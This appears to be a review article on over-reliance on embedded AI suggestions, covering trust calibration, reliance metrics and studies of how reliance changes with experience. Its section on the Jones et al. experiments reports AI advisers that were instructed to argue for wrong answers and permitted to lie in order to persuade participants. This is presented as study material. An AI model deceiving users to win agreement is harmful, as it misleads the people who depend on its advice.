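# Over-reliance on embedded AI suggestions in early adoption, and how it affects trust calibration

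## What over-reliance and trust calibration mean, and how they are measured

An embedded AI suggestion is AI output that appears inside a task the user is already doing, often before the user asks for help. For example, a code editor offers the next lines of a program, a mail program offers a drafted reply, and recruiting software ranks job applicants. Over-reliance means accepting such suggestions when they are wrong. Psychologists and engineers who studied pilots, ships' crews and plant operators developed most of the vocabulary in the 1990s and early 2000s, and AI researchers have since adopted it, though not always with the same meanings. Much of the interest now is in whether people over-rely most while a system is new to them, and whether experience then corrects this.

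Suppose an employee asks human resources whether the company pays for home internet. A language model drafts an answer from the policy document and places it in the reply box before the person responsible opens the message. That person can send the draft, edit it, or delete it and write their own. Sending it saves a few minutes if it is right, but passes on an error if it promises a payment that isn't in the policy. The only sure way to check is to read the policy.

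Ashktorab, Desmond and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation*, gave 34 people eight tasks of roughly this kind. Some of the model's drafts contained invented facts. People kept a draft whole, trimmed it, or borrowed from it. Some who had already written a correct answer pasted the model's text after it, even where the two contradicted each other. Most research simplifies this range of behavior to accepting or rejecting, and the definitions below do the same.

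Reliance is acting on a suggestion. Over-reliance is the share of wrong suggestions that a person accepts, and under-reliance is the share of right suggestions that they reject. Automation bias is a tendency to favour an automated suggestion over other evidence, including one's own correct judgement. Many writers use it as a synonym for over-reliance, but it is only one possible cause. For example, someone who sends an AI draft that gets a policy wrong has over-relied, but if they had never seen the policy, they had no better judgement to override.

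### Trust and its calibration

*Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. In its model, beliefs about a system shape trust, trust shapes the intention to rely on the system, and the intention becomes behaviour only if circumstances allow. For example, an operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to switch it on. Conversely, *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a bank customer who distrusts the adviser but still concludes that following the advice is the best option available.

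A questionnaire about trust is a weak substitute for observing what people do. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's answers on a trust scale correlated with their tendency to follow the AI's advice at r = 0.425, which means the answers accounted for only about 18% of the variation in behaviour.

Calibration is the fit between a person's trust and what the system can do. Lee and See draw it as a graph with the system's capability along the bottom and trust up the side. Trust matches capability on the diagonal, exceeds it above the diagonal (overtrust), and falls short of it below (distrust). They add two properties that a single average would not show, resolution and specificity. Resolution is how finely trust tracks differences in capability. If a system goes from poor to excellent and the user's trust hardly changes, resolution is low.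 Specificity is how closely trust is matched to particular parts of the system and particular moments. High functional specificity means a person judges each function separately, and high temporal specificity means their trust follows changes in capability from moment to moment.

Calibration on average is not enough. Suppose the model that drafts the replies is right on 95% of questions about holidays and 50% of questions about tax, and two thirds of all questions are about holidays. Its overall accuracy is 80%. A user who expects it to be right 80% of the time on every topic is perfectly calibrated on average, but will still accept too many of its tax answers.

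Calibration is also hard to measure because it requires measuring both the person's trust and the system's performance. *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems* (Rehman, 2026) surveyed 342 AI users in South Korea and asked whether their trust matched their system's performance. Those who trusted more also rated their own calibration higher (a standardised coefficient of 0.631). But people who trust too much could well give the same answers, and Rehman states that self-assessed calibration may differ from actual calibration.

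Two older terms describe behaviour. In a 1997 paper on how people use automation, Parasuraman and Riley call overreliance "misuse", which includes failing to monitor a machine as well as making bad decisions. They call the neglect or underuse of automation "disuse", which they say is commonly caused by false alarms. Lee and See give examples of both. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not intervene when the navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit. Any remedy for misuse has to be judged partly by how much disuse it causes.

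### Why the acceptance rate misleads

The easiest number for a software company to collect is the acceptance rate, the share of all suggestions that users accept. It cannot measure over-reliance, because it counts right and wrong suggestions together. If 80 of 100 suggestions are right, one user could accept all 80 plus 10 wrong ones, while another accepts 70 right ones and all 20 wrong ones. Both have an acceptance rate of 90%, but the second user accepted twice as many wrong suggestions.

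| | User A | User B |
|---|---|---|
| Right suggestions accepted, of 80 | 76 | 80 |
| Wrong suggestions accepted, of 20 | 14 | 10 |
| Acceptance rate | 90% | 90% |
| Over-reliance | 70% | 50% |
| Under-reliance | 5% | 0% |

User B tells right from wrong better in both directions, and the acceptance rate gives no hint of it. With 80 right suggestions in 100, an acceptance rate of 90% is compatible with any level of over-reliance from 50% to 100%. The rate also moves when the user does not. If an update makes 95 suggestions in 100 right and user B goes on accepting every right one and half of the wrong ones, B's acceptance rate climbs to 97.5% while over-reliance stays at 50%. (Signal detection theory, which separates the ability to tell two things apart from the general readiness to say yes, starts from the same pair of rates.)

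*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found that they measured reliance in different ways. Thirteen reported over-reliance and only eight reported under-reliance. Eight reported the agreement fraction, the share of a person's decisions that match the AI's. Like the acceptance rate, it ignores whether the AI was right. Eight reported the switch fraction, which *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines as the share of initial disagreements in which the person switches to the AI's answer. This comes closer to measuring the AI's influence, but it also ignores whether the AI was right. The review excluded studies with no objective measure of whether reliance was appropriate, so measurement in the wider literature is probably worse.

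Separating right suggestions from wrong ones requires an answer key, and the key can be wrong. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026), 51 participants labelled medical images with AI help. Under the original labels, on all 50 images, over-reliance came to 15.6% of trials. Under an independent radiologist standard, on the 27 images that were unambiguous, it came to 7.8%. Part of the difference lies in the choice of images, since the second figure leaves out the unclear ones. But the new labels also shifted verdicts on five images, and in both directions: 101 acts of agreement stopped counting as over-reliance and 51 started to. (These percentages take all trials with AI as their base. Taken over the wrong suggestions alone, as in the definition above, they would be higher.)

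Researchers can plant errors so that they know which suggestions are wrong. In *Tailored to you* (2026), a longitudinal study of personalised language models, participants listed unusual uses for a paperclip and could draw on twenty ready-made AI suggestions. Ten of these were impossible, such as using the paperclip as a doorstop, and the study measured over-reliance as the number of those ten that a participant copied. This method is somewhat artificial, because planted errors may not resemble the ones a real system makes.

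Even with a perfect answer key, a high over-reliance rate does not prove carelessness. Suppose a user gets 60% of cases right alone and works with a system that gets 80% right. If the user cannot tell its good suggestions from its bad ones, they do best by accepting all of them, which makes their over-reliance 100%. Schemmer and colleagues make the general point that when errors are random and undetectable, performance is best if people always follow whichever of the two, human or AI, is more accurate. *Appropriate reliance on GenAI*, a Microsoft research synthesis by Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu, therefore distinguishes grading by outcome (was this suggestion wrong?) from grading by strategy (was it sensible to expect this suggestion to be right?). Nearly all the experiments grade by outcome. Both kinds of grading assess suggestions one at a time, so neither can detect a bias that appears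 only across many cases. For that, researchers use bias metrics, which compare a system's treatment of different groups.

### Counting only the disagreements

There is a further gap in the simple definition. When a person accepts a wrong suggestion, did the suggestion mislead them, or would they have made the same mistake alone? Schemmer and colleagues answer this by asking for a decision twice, once before the AI's advice and once after. They then discard every case in which the first answer and the advice agree, because a person who keeps an answer that the AI has just confirmed may be relying on either. The remaining cases give two ratios. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) covers the cases in which the person starts out wrong and the advice is right:

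$$\text{RAIR} = \frac{\text{cases in which the person switches to the right advice}}{\text{all cases with a wrong first answer and right advice}}$$

Relative self-reliance (RSR) covers the cases in which the person starts out right and the advice is wrong:

$$\text{RSR} = \frac{\text{cases in which the person keeps the right answer}}{\text{all cases with a right first answer and wrong advice}}$$

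Both run from 0 to 1, and a person who scored 1 on both would take every useful correction and refuse every harmful one.

Suppose each case is a yes-or-no question and user A from the table writes down an answer before seeing the suggestion. On the 20 cases with wrong suggestions, A starts out wrong on 8 and right on 12. A accepts all 8 suggestions that match the initial wrong answers and switches to the wrong answer on 6 of the other 12. Over-reliance by the simple count is 14 out of 20, or 70%. RSR is 6 out of 12, or 50%, because A keeps half of the initially right answers. On the 80 cases with right suggestions, suppose A starts out wrong on 30 and switches on 26 of them, which makes RAIR 87%. The simple count overstates how often the suggestions misled A, because A had already chosen the wrong answer in 8 of the 14 cases.

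Schemmer and colleagues measured these ratios in 200 people who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Each person saw 16 reviews, chosen so that the AI was right on exactly half. Among those who received the AI's verdict without an explanation, RAIR was 29.59% and RSR was 71.87%. These first-time users erred more by under-relying on the AI, rejecting most of the advice that would have corrected their mistakes. Highlighting the words that had influenced the AI's verdict raised RAIR to 38.87% and barely changed RSR. The result rules out the idea that people accept whatever a new system offers, but it is weak evidence of how newcomers treat a good system, because an AI that is right half the time on a two-way question does no better than chance.

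Researchers have since used the labels in different ways. Passi and colleagues count all agreement with correct output as "correct AI reliance", including cases in which the person already had the right answer, which Schemmer and colleagues deliberately exclude. Percentages with similar names can therefore measure different things in different papers.

The two-step design has a more serious drawback for embedded suggestions. A drafted reply or a code completion arrives before the user has formed an answer, but 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed asked for a decision before showing the advice. Only 4 showed the advice from the start (some did both). Ashktorab and colleagues note that designers use such an initial decision as a remedy for over-reliance, so the two-step experiments may understate how often people accept wrong suggestions in ordinary software.

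A comparison group that works without AI avoids this problem. In *Human-AI Collaborative Game Testing with Vision Language Models* (2025), people looked for defects in video games, some with an AI that described the scene. Where the description was wrong, people with the AI were correct 35.2% of the time, about six percentage points lower than the 41.5% for people working by hand. Without the second group, an experimenter could not have known that most of the mistakes on those scenes would have happened anyway.

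### When overall accuracy hides the loss

The largest recent data set on the problem shows how much a single accuracy figure can leave out. For *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgements from 416 paid raters on 3,957 questions about AI output, such as whether an agent's plan was safe or a model was being deceptive. Sampura Research led the work, with co-authors at other institutions including Stanford University and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems.

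Some raters worked alone. Others saw up to three candidate answers from Anthropic's model Sonnet, in random order and with short reasons. A third group worked with Google's Gemini, which split each question into smaller ones and filled in answers that the rater could edit. These prefilled answers were embedded suggestions in the full sense. On one of the eight sets of questions, Gemini had filled in 96% of the boxes, so the raters mostly reviewed its answers.

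The human verdict on each question was the most common answer among three raters. It was right on 62.5% of questions without help, 61.7% with the candidate list and 64.5% with the filled-in answers. Overall accuracy changed little, but it fell sharply on the questions that the models, answering by themselves, got wrong. The fall was from 36.7% to 20.6% for Sonnet and the candidate list, and from 36.2% to 21.8% for Gemini and the filled-in answers. On the questions the models got right, human accuracy rose by 7.3 and 11.5 points, respectively. Sonnet was wrong on about a third of the questions, and the candidate list led to about 220 fewer correct verdicts there. It led to about 190 more on the other two thirds, so overall accuracy dropped by only 0.8 points.

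For anyone who employs people to catch an AI's mistakes, the 220 matter more than the total, but they are not a clean measure of over-reliance. Shi and colleagues recruited the groups in separate rounds and have no record of random assignment, so they describe the comparison as observational. "Wrong" also refers to the model's answer when tested alone, which was not always the advice the rater saw. When Sonnet's top-ranked candidate was wrong and another on the list was right, raters who picked from the list chose the right one only 11% of the time on one set of questions and 16% on another. The screen did not show Sonnet's ranking, so they could not have been following it. More likely, the wrong answer looked plausible to them for much the same reasons that the model produced it, which points away from simple deference. The fall is large and appears with both tools, so the warning about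 overall accuracy holds whatever the causes.

### What "early" means

Claims about early over-reliance conflate at least three periods. The shortest is a person's first trials within one session. In an experiment in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), for instance, the early phase was four introductory questions on which the assistant argued for the right answer either every time or never. The next is a person's first weeks or months with a tool at work. The longest is an organisation's rollout, when the tool is new to everybody and nobody has settled who checks what. A clerk who joins in the third year of a rollout is early in their own use of the tool but late in the organisation's, and has heard colleagues' opinions of it before using it. Lee and See note that reputation and gossip shape trust before any direct contact.

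A person can know a subject thoroughly and still be a beginner at spotting a given AI system's errors. In *EduPanel* (2026), teaching experts checked an AI's assessments of teaching videos. They caught 44% of the errors that the researchers had planted and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct assessments.

Almost all the experimental evidence concerns the first of these periods. Twenty of the 22 studies in Raees and Papangelis's review used lay people or crowd workers, and the reviewers say that how reliance develops over time is under-explored. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) is typical in length. Its 240 participants judged 16 cases each and took a median of 17 minutes.

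A study that measures newcomers' over-reliance only once can show how high it is, but not whether it changes with experience. If the study found that newcomers accept 60% of wrong suggestions, the same people might accept 30%, 60% or 80% after six months. Researchers would have to measure over-reliance again later to show that it is worst at the start.

Comparing newcomers with experienced users on a single day does not show whether individuals change with experience, because the experienced users are the ones who stayed. Lee and See describe a loop in which people who distrust a system stop using it, see less of what it can do, and so have little reason to change their minds. After six months, the remaining users may trust the system more than newcomers do, even if no individual has changed. The system also changes. If updates remove the obvious errors first, the remaining errors are harder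 to spot, and over-reliance can rise even though users check exactly as before. A sound test follows the same people and gives them wrong suggestions that are similarly hard to spot at each stage. It also has to record whether they received ground-truth feedback, meaning they were told the right answer afterwards. Schemmer and colleagues gave none during their 16 main trials, so their participants had little chance to learn from the AI's mistakes.

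There are three competing accounts of what such a test would find. In the first, people expect too much of a new system and become more selective as they see its errors, so over-reliance starts high and falls. In the second, new users are careful but check less as the system becomes familiar, much as the experienced developers described in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) come to assume that code is correct if it passes its tests. In the third, acceptance depends mainly on how much effort checking takes and how the interface presents the suggestion, so over-reliance should stay roughly level until one of those changes.

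## The view that people trust a new system too much and learn from its errors

People who start using a new system have no record of its performance, so they guess how reliable it is. Their guess is likely to be high because the machines they already know, such as calculators and spreadsheets, rarely get a sum wrong. If the system is less reliable than they guessed, they accept too many suggestions at first and become more selective as they see errors. On this view, early over-reliance is a reasonable mistake that experience corrects, so an organisation introducing a tool mainly has to prevent serious harm in the first weeks.

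The view also gives a reason for trust to fall faster than it rises. Suppose a new user thinks there is a 95% chance that a system is right 99% of the time, and a 5% chance that it is right only 70% of the time. The user then expects about 98% of its suggestions to be right. A right suggestion is only 1.4 times as likely from the good system as from the poor one (0.99 ÷ 0.70), so it changes the user's estimate little, but a wrong suggestion is 30 times as likely from the poor one (0.30 ÷ 0.01). After a single error, Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives a 39% chance that the system is the good one. The user now expects only 81% of suggestions to be right, and would need about ten right ones in a row to get back to 98%.

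Trust ratings show a similar asymmetry. In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021), 75 people tried to recognise images they had seen earlier, with recommendations from an automated aid, and rated their trust in the aid after each of 40 trials. The aid's failures changed their ratings more than its successes did.

### The perfect automation schema

Mary Dzindolet of Cameron University in Oklahoma and several co-authors called the high initial guess the "perfect automation schema", meaning the expectation that machines hardly ever err. A schema is a set of expectations about a type of thing, which a person applies to each new example.

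The idea comes from tasks like the one in *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001). Students looked at about 200 slides of terrain at Fort Sill, a US Army post, for three quarters of a second each, and judged whether a camouflaged soldier was in the picture. A program called a contrast detector also labeled each slide "present" or "absent". In one version, the students saw the label before answering and knew that the detector was right 60%, 75% or 90% of the time. At all three levels of accuracy, they over-relied on the detector more than they under-relied on it. Their estimated error rate was 27% when the detector was wrong and 13% when it was right.

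In another version, the students answered first and then saw the detector's verdict. At the end, they chose whether to earn coupons from their own answers or the detector's, at 50 cents in cafeteria coupons for each right answer on ten random slides. Before choosing, some of them learned how many errors they and the detector had made. Even among those who knew that the detector had done far better, 81% chose their own answers.

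Dzindolet, Pierce and colleagues (2002) compared automated and human aids in three visual detection experiments with nearly 275 students. The students rated the automated aids more favourably but were more likely to neglect them than the human aids. The proposed explanation was a "perfect automation schema", an expectation that machines will be nearly perfect, which makes a machine's mistakes stand out more than a human helper's and do more damage. *The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, 2003) added three studies in which students at first considered an automated aid trustworthy. After seeing it err, they distrusted even reliable aids unless they were told why the aid might err.

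These experiments are better evidence that trust falls after errors than that people over-rely on a system early on. Dzindolet and colleagues inferred the schema from a gap between ratings and behaviour, but that behaviour was under-reliance. Psychologists now call the tendency to drop an algorithm after seeing it err "algorithm aversion". Over-reliance was more common than under-reliance only when the detector's verdict came first, regardless of the detector's accuracy, which suggests that timing mattered more than beliefs about the machine. Later evidence for the schema is mixed, and Rieger, Kugler and colleagues note in *The (Im)perfect Automation Schema* that more recent research contradicts it.

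### Five conversations with an adviser

The students with the detector knew its accuracy from the start but got no running feedback, and Dzindolet and colleagues suggested in 2001 that feedback after every trial might make accuracy matter. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, a more recent paper by Cameron Jones and colleagues, reports four experiments that varied this feedback with modern AI. The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance.

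Participants first answered 30 two-option questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, and said how confident they were. One question was whether the water level in a swimming pool goes up or down when someone takes a rock out of a floating canoe and puts it in the pool. (It goes down.) Participants got about half right. Each then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and answered again.

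The adviser was GPT-4.5, which OpenAI has since retired. Jones and colleagues told it which answer to argue for and allowed it to lie. On the first four questions it argued for the right answer every time (the helpful adviser), half the time (mixed) or never (unhelpful). On the fifth it always disagreed with the participant. The persuasion rate is the share of initial disagreements in which the participant switched to the adviser's answer.

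In Experiment 1, 123 psychology students learned the right answer after every conversation. Over the first four questions, the helpful adviser's persuasion rate rose from 80% to 95%, while the mixed adviser's fell from 77% to 54% and the unhelpful adviser's fell from 56% to 35%. Each percentage is based on only about twenty disagreements, but the view predicts both falls. The unhelpful adviser started lower because it was arguing for wrong answers on questions where participants felt sure of themselves, and many held out. It had no record yet that could have lowered its rate.

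The fifth question was one the participant had been much less sure about. The helpful adviser persuaded 95% of people on this question, the mixed one 80% and the unhelpful one 61%. Jones and colleagues estimate that about 40% would have switched by chance, given how unsure they were. So most people still followed the unhelpful adviser on a question they knew little about, even after seeing on screen that it had been wrong all four times. They also rated its reliability at an average of 2.5 out of 7, so many relied on an adviser they did not trust.

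Experiment 2 repeated the procedure with 128 students and no feedback, and the students showed no sign of learning. On the fifth question, the helpful, mixed and unhelpful advisers persuaded 90%, 88% and 89% of them, and persuasion showed no trend over the first four questions. Jones and colleagues had predicted that people would notice an unreliable adviser even without feedback, for instance when it contradicted something they knew.

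Experiment 3 randomly assigned 420 students to receive feedback or no feedback. The last question was now the one each participant had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), and the adviser always argued for the wrong answer. Participants who were persuaded on this question were therefore over-relying on the adviser, since they had already answered it correctly on their own. Half of the design replaced the conversation with a static hint, a single message that gave an answer without reasons. The table shows how many people gave up their correct answer.

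| Adviser's record on the first four questions | Conversation, feedback | Conversation, no feedback | Hint, feedback | Hint, no feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right every time | 67% | 38% | 25% | 19% |
| Wrong every time | 21% | 48% | 6% | 16% |

With feedback, the always-wrong adviser persuaded far fewer people than the always-right one. Without feedback, it persuaded slightly more, 48% against 38%, though that difference could easily be chance. Even without feedback, when people disagreed with the adviser on the first four questions, they adopted its answer more often when it argued for the truth (81% of the time) than when it didn't (48%). But its earlier false claims did not make them less willing to believe it later. Jones and colleagues suggest that people were confident enough to keep their own answer, but not confident enough to conclude that the adviser was unreliable.

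Pescetelli and Yeung found in 2021 that people could tell good advisers from bad ones without feedback, because a good adviser more often agrees with what they already know. Jones and colleagues removed this cue by picking questions so that participants were wrong on half of the first four, and having the adviser disagree on half. At work, people are usually right about the things they are sure of, so when an assistant contradicts them, that is some evidence that it is wrong. The experiments therefore probably understate what a knowledgeable user can learn without feedback.

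### Trust can be gained as well as lost

Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in language models starts high and "is lost rather than gained". This conclusion matches the view well, but it does not fit easily with the helpful adviser's rise from 80% to 95% in Experiment 1.

Experiment 4 tested this directly, using the newer GPT-5 and American adults recruited online, all of whom got feedback. On the first question, before either adviser had a record, the helpful and mixed versions of GPT-5 together won 83% of disagreements. On the last question the helpful version won 90%, which is not a statistically significant rise. However, the two figures are not comparable, because about 80% of the advisers' claims were true on the first question and half on the last, and true claims are generally easier to defend. Jones and colleagues therefore also compared the helpful version's 90% with the mixed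 version's result on the first question, where about half of its claims were true and it won 74% of disagreements. That difference is significant (p = 0.041), but they had not planned the analysis, and another way of adjusting for truth gave a weaker result (p = 0.098).

The table from Experiment 3 contains stronger evidence that people gain trust. Among people whose adviser had been right four times, 67% of those who received feedback gave up their correct answer, compared with 38% of those who did not. With about fifty people in each group, the 29-point gap is unlikely to be chance. The four experiments are most consistent with each other if reliance starts high, which leaves it little room to rise, and feedback then raises or lowers it.

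This is a problem for the idea that experience cures over-reliance, because everyone in that 67% was wrong to give way. Feedback had correctly taught them that the adviser had been good so far, but the first time its advice was bad, they dropped an answer they had been almost certain of. In Experiment 1, participants gave way to the helpful adviser in 96% of the cases in which its last claim was false. Visible errors will reduce over-reliance on a system that errs often. If the system is nearly always right, learning from feedback can increase over-reliance, because it brings trust closer to the system's average accuracy and leaves people less prepared for the exceptions.

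### Whether the high start comes from beliefs about machines

In Experiment 3, hints that gave only an answer and were labeled as coming from an LLM (large language model) assistant persuaded people with feedback in only about 30% of disagreements on the first question, compared with 61% to 74% for conversations. This is evidence against the view that people accept early suggestions because they expect machines to be nearly perfect, since that expectation should make a bare answer enough to persuade them. However, the instructions called the source of the hints an "experimental" AI assistant, which may have lowered expectations.

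Experiment 4 also had some participants play the adviser. Across all conversations, people ended up agreeing with GPT-5 83% of the time and with human advisers 65% of the time. On the last question, GPT-5 persuaded 90% of people after a helpful record and 55% after a mixed one, while human advisers persuaded 51% and 45%, which are too close to distinguish. Errors therefore reduced the machine's influence much more than the humans', as the perfect automation schema implies.

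But participants did not know which kind of adviser they had. Of those with a human adviser, 53% thought it was an AI, and this belief made no detectable difference to how often they were persuaded (the two rates were 51% and 47%). GPT-5's messages, however, were about four times as long as the humans', and it used mathematics in 59% of conversations, against 13% for the humans. When arguing for a true answer, it made false statements in 5% of conversations, while the humans did so in 35%. The high initial trust in these experiments probably came more from fluent, detailed arguments than from a belief that machines are perfect.

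It is unclear how this applies to embedded suggestions. A code completion or a ranked candidate usually comes without an argument, like the hints, which persuaded few people. But the hints had to change answers that participants had already given with confidence, while an embedded suggestion usually appears before the user has an answer.

The experiments also differ from ordinary use in other ways. The evidence that people need feedback comes entirely from psychology students at one university, because Experiment 4 had no group without feedback. Participants earned nothing for right answers. The model argued to win, unlike an ordinary assistant, although GPT-4.5 sometimes conceded (in 8% of conversations in Experiment 3). All five conversations took place in a single session.

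### How fast people learn from errors they can see

Even people who see every result from a tool adjust only a little to its errors. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 American adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram, of which one, three or five failed. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool, which would earn them 50 cents if it drew the right diagram. Someone who took the record at face value and cared only about the average payoff would bid 45 cents after one failure, 35 after three and 25 after five. Participants bid an average of 27, 24 and 21 cents.

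The low bids may have been reasonable, since success also depended on the participant's own written instructions to the tool. If participants marked down every bid by 40% for this reason, that would explain the 27 cents. But their bids should then have fallen to 15 cents after five failures, and they fell only to 21. Participants noticed the errors but lowered their bids by about half as much as the tool's record warranted.

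Anthis and colleagues also varied which diagrams the tool got wrong. They predicted that failures on the simplest diagrams would reduce trust the most, as they should if broken expectations drive the loss of trust. Bids averaged 23 cents after failures on easy diagrams and 25 cents after failures on hard ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, directly measured how slowly people revise their estimates of an AI's accuracy. Their 240 participants used one simulated AI for grammar checking, travel planning and questions about images, and reported how accurate they thought it was. The AI's accuracy was fixed within each task but differed between tasks. People revised their estimates in the right direction, but only about half as far as Bayes' rule prescribes. They also carried their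 estimates from one task to the next, so that someone who ended a task with an estimate ten points higher tended to start the next with one three to four points higher. Even users who are familiar with a system may therefore misjudge it on a new task. For example, someone who has watched an assistant do well at grammar may start out trusting its travel plans too much, and then correct this only about half as much as they should.

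Behaviour may change less than beliefs do. *A Framework of Automation Use* describes experiments from the early 1990s in which Lee and Moray had people run a simulated orange juice plant for two hours a day over three days. Participants could switch each of the plant's three subsystems between manual and automatic control at any time, and one subsystem failed from time to time. They rarely changed their settings, even after a failure.

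### When errors at work can correct anyone

Users can learn from an error only if they find out about it soon enough to remember the decision and can tell that the suggestion was to blame. In many cases they don't find out, because people mostly ask AI about things they don't know. Across the four experiments, Jones and colleagues estimate that people who were 90% confident in their first answer were about 17 percentage points less likely to accept a false claim than a true one. At 50% confidence, the difference was about one point.

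Code completions probably come closest to meeting all three conditions. If a completion calls a function that doesn't exist, the program fails within seconds and the programmer can see which line is at fault. But a completion that leaves a security hole may pass the same tests as a sound one. Someone might find the flaw a year later, after several people have edited the file, and by then nobody may remember that the line began as a suggestion.

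People get less feedback on errors in drafted replies. Suppose a draft wrongly tells an employee that the company pays for home internet, and someone in human resources sends it. The employee submits a claim a month later, and the accounts department rejects it. The person who sent the reply may never hear about this, and would then trust the next draft just as much.

Errors are even harder to learn from in hiring. An employer needs months to see how a new employee turns out, and a poor result could be due to the manager or the team as easily as to the software that ranked the applicants. Even after years of using the software, the employer usually learns nothing about good applicants it ranked too low, because they went to work somewhere else.

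## The view that new users are careful and checking declines with use

In the second account of early over-reliance, new users read each suggestion closely because they don't know how good the tool is. Nearly all the suggestions turn out to be right, and users who never hear about the tool's errors see only its successes. Checking comes to seem less worthwhile, and after some weeks they accept suggestions at a glance. On this account, over-reliance starts low and rises, and most of the harm comes months after the launch, when people have stopped worrying about the tool. "Early" in this section means a person's first weeks or months with a tool, although in some of the data below the whole organisation was new to it as well.

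### Complacency and the value of one more check

Engineering psychologists call this decline complacency. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the research on it in 2010, much of it from simulations of cockpit and control-room work. They describe complacency as poor monitoring of an automated system, which shows when people miss failures they would have caught doing the task by hand. It occurs mainly when people have several tasks at once, because they attend to whatever seems to need it, and a machine that has been working well doesn't seem to. They found it in experts as well as novices, and simple practice did not remove it. They also describe a loop in which a person checks less, nothing bad happens, and the person then checks even less.

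Checking less can be sensible. In the example of drafted replies about company policy, suppose that reading the policy takes three minutes and always exposes an error, while a wrong reply takes an hour to fix. Checking then saves time on average only if more than one draft in 20 is wrong. A new user with no idea how good the tool is might treat every error rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. After *n* correct drafts in a row, their estimate of the chance that the next one is wrong is 1/(*n* + 2), by Laplace's rule of succession. That estimate falls to one in 20 after 18 correct drafts, and after the 19th, checking takes more time than they can expect it to save.

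A tool that is wrong 10% of the time is well worth checking, but it has a 14% chance of getting its first 19 drafts right (0.9 to the power of 19). About one newcomer in seven would therefore stop checking too soon. They would then find no more errors, so nothing would prompt them to start checking again. If an update later made the tool worse, users who had been right to stop would miss the new errors for the same reason.

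The acceptance rate would barely change if users stopped checking. If a tool is wrong in five of every 100 suggestions, a user who catches every error accepts 95, and one who has stopped checking accepts all 100. The acceptance rate rises by only five percentage points, while over-reliance, measured as the share of wrong suggestions accepted, rises from 0 to 100%.

Some experiments find more over-reliance after more exposure. In a thesis on AI decision support, Zelun Tony Zhang reports that people in one experiment were especially prone to over-rely on AI recommendations when decisions were hard and after repeated interactions with the AI. Explanations that showed the features behind a recommendation did not effectively reduce this. Jones and colleagues found a similar effect for reliable systems in their persuasion experiments, where students who had learned that their adviser was right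 four times in a row were more willing to drop a correct answer for its wrong one. These experiments cover repeated trials rather than months of work, for which the evidence comes mainly from usage logs, interviews and surveys.

### More automatic approval in Claude Code

The most detailed logs come from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which edits files and runs commands for a programmer. When Anthropic collected the data, the agent asked permission before each action by default, so each action was a suggestion the user could accept or refuse. Users could also turn on full auto-approval, which accepted every action in advance.

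Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares users by how many sessions they had completed. Those with fewer than 50 used full auto-approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and those with about 750 used it in more than 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns (a turn is one stretch of work by the agent), compared with about 5% for people with around ten sessions.

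Anthropic's explanation is that people change how they supervise. Newcomers approve each action before it happens, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. Both interruption rates are low, though. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, a news report on the study, notes that even experienced users let more than 90% of the agent's steps run uninterrupted.

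The doubling of auto-approval shows the decline in checking that this account predicts only if newcomers were really examining the actions they approved. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a later post defending that default, reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts and suggests that manual review can become habitual. De Jong's *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026) warns that when prompts ask people to reflect on AI output, people may also learn to answer without thinking, much as they dismiss repeated security warnings. If approval has become a habit, a user who switches the prompts off may be giving up very little checking.

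The 97% figure can't prove this, because it is another acceptance rate. If only two commands in 100 were harmful, the three that users refused could include both. The figure also combines new and experienced users, so it can't show whether approval became more automatic with time.

### Trust and acceptance over months of use

The largest record of acceptance over time comes from GitHub's code completion tool, Copilot, though the data is now old. Dohmke, Iansiti and Richards (2023), in *Sea Change in Software Development*, analysed 934,533 users during the product's first year on general sale. Developers accepted about 30% of suggestions in their first three months and a larger share after that, and the rise showed no sign of levelling off after six months. Dohmke and colleagues, one of whom worked for GitHub and the other two for a consultancy or a business school, treat the rise as a productivity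 gain and as evidence that developers come to trust the tool more. They say in a footnote that research into possible over-reliance was still under way.

The trend was much steeper at the company described in *Intuition to Evidence* (2025), where acceptance of an AI coding tool's output rose from 4.7% to 38.0% in six months. But the tool had about ten users at the start and 250 later, so the two figures come from largely different groups of people.

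Neither study counted wrong suggestions, so neither measured over-reliance. The rise in acceptance could reflect growing complacency, but newcomers could also have been too suspicious at first and rejected a lot of good code. In that case, experience would have reduced under-reliance.

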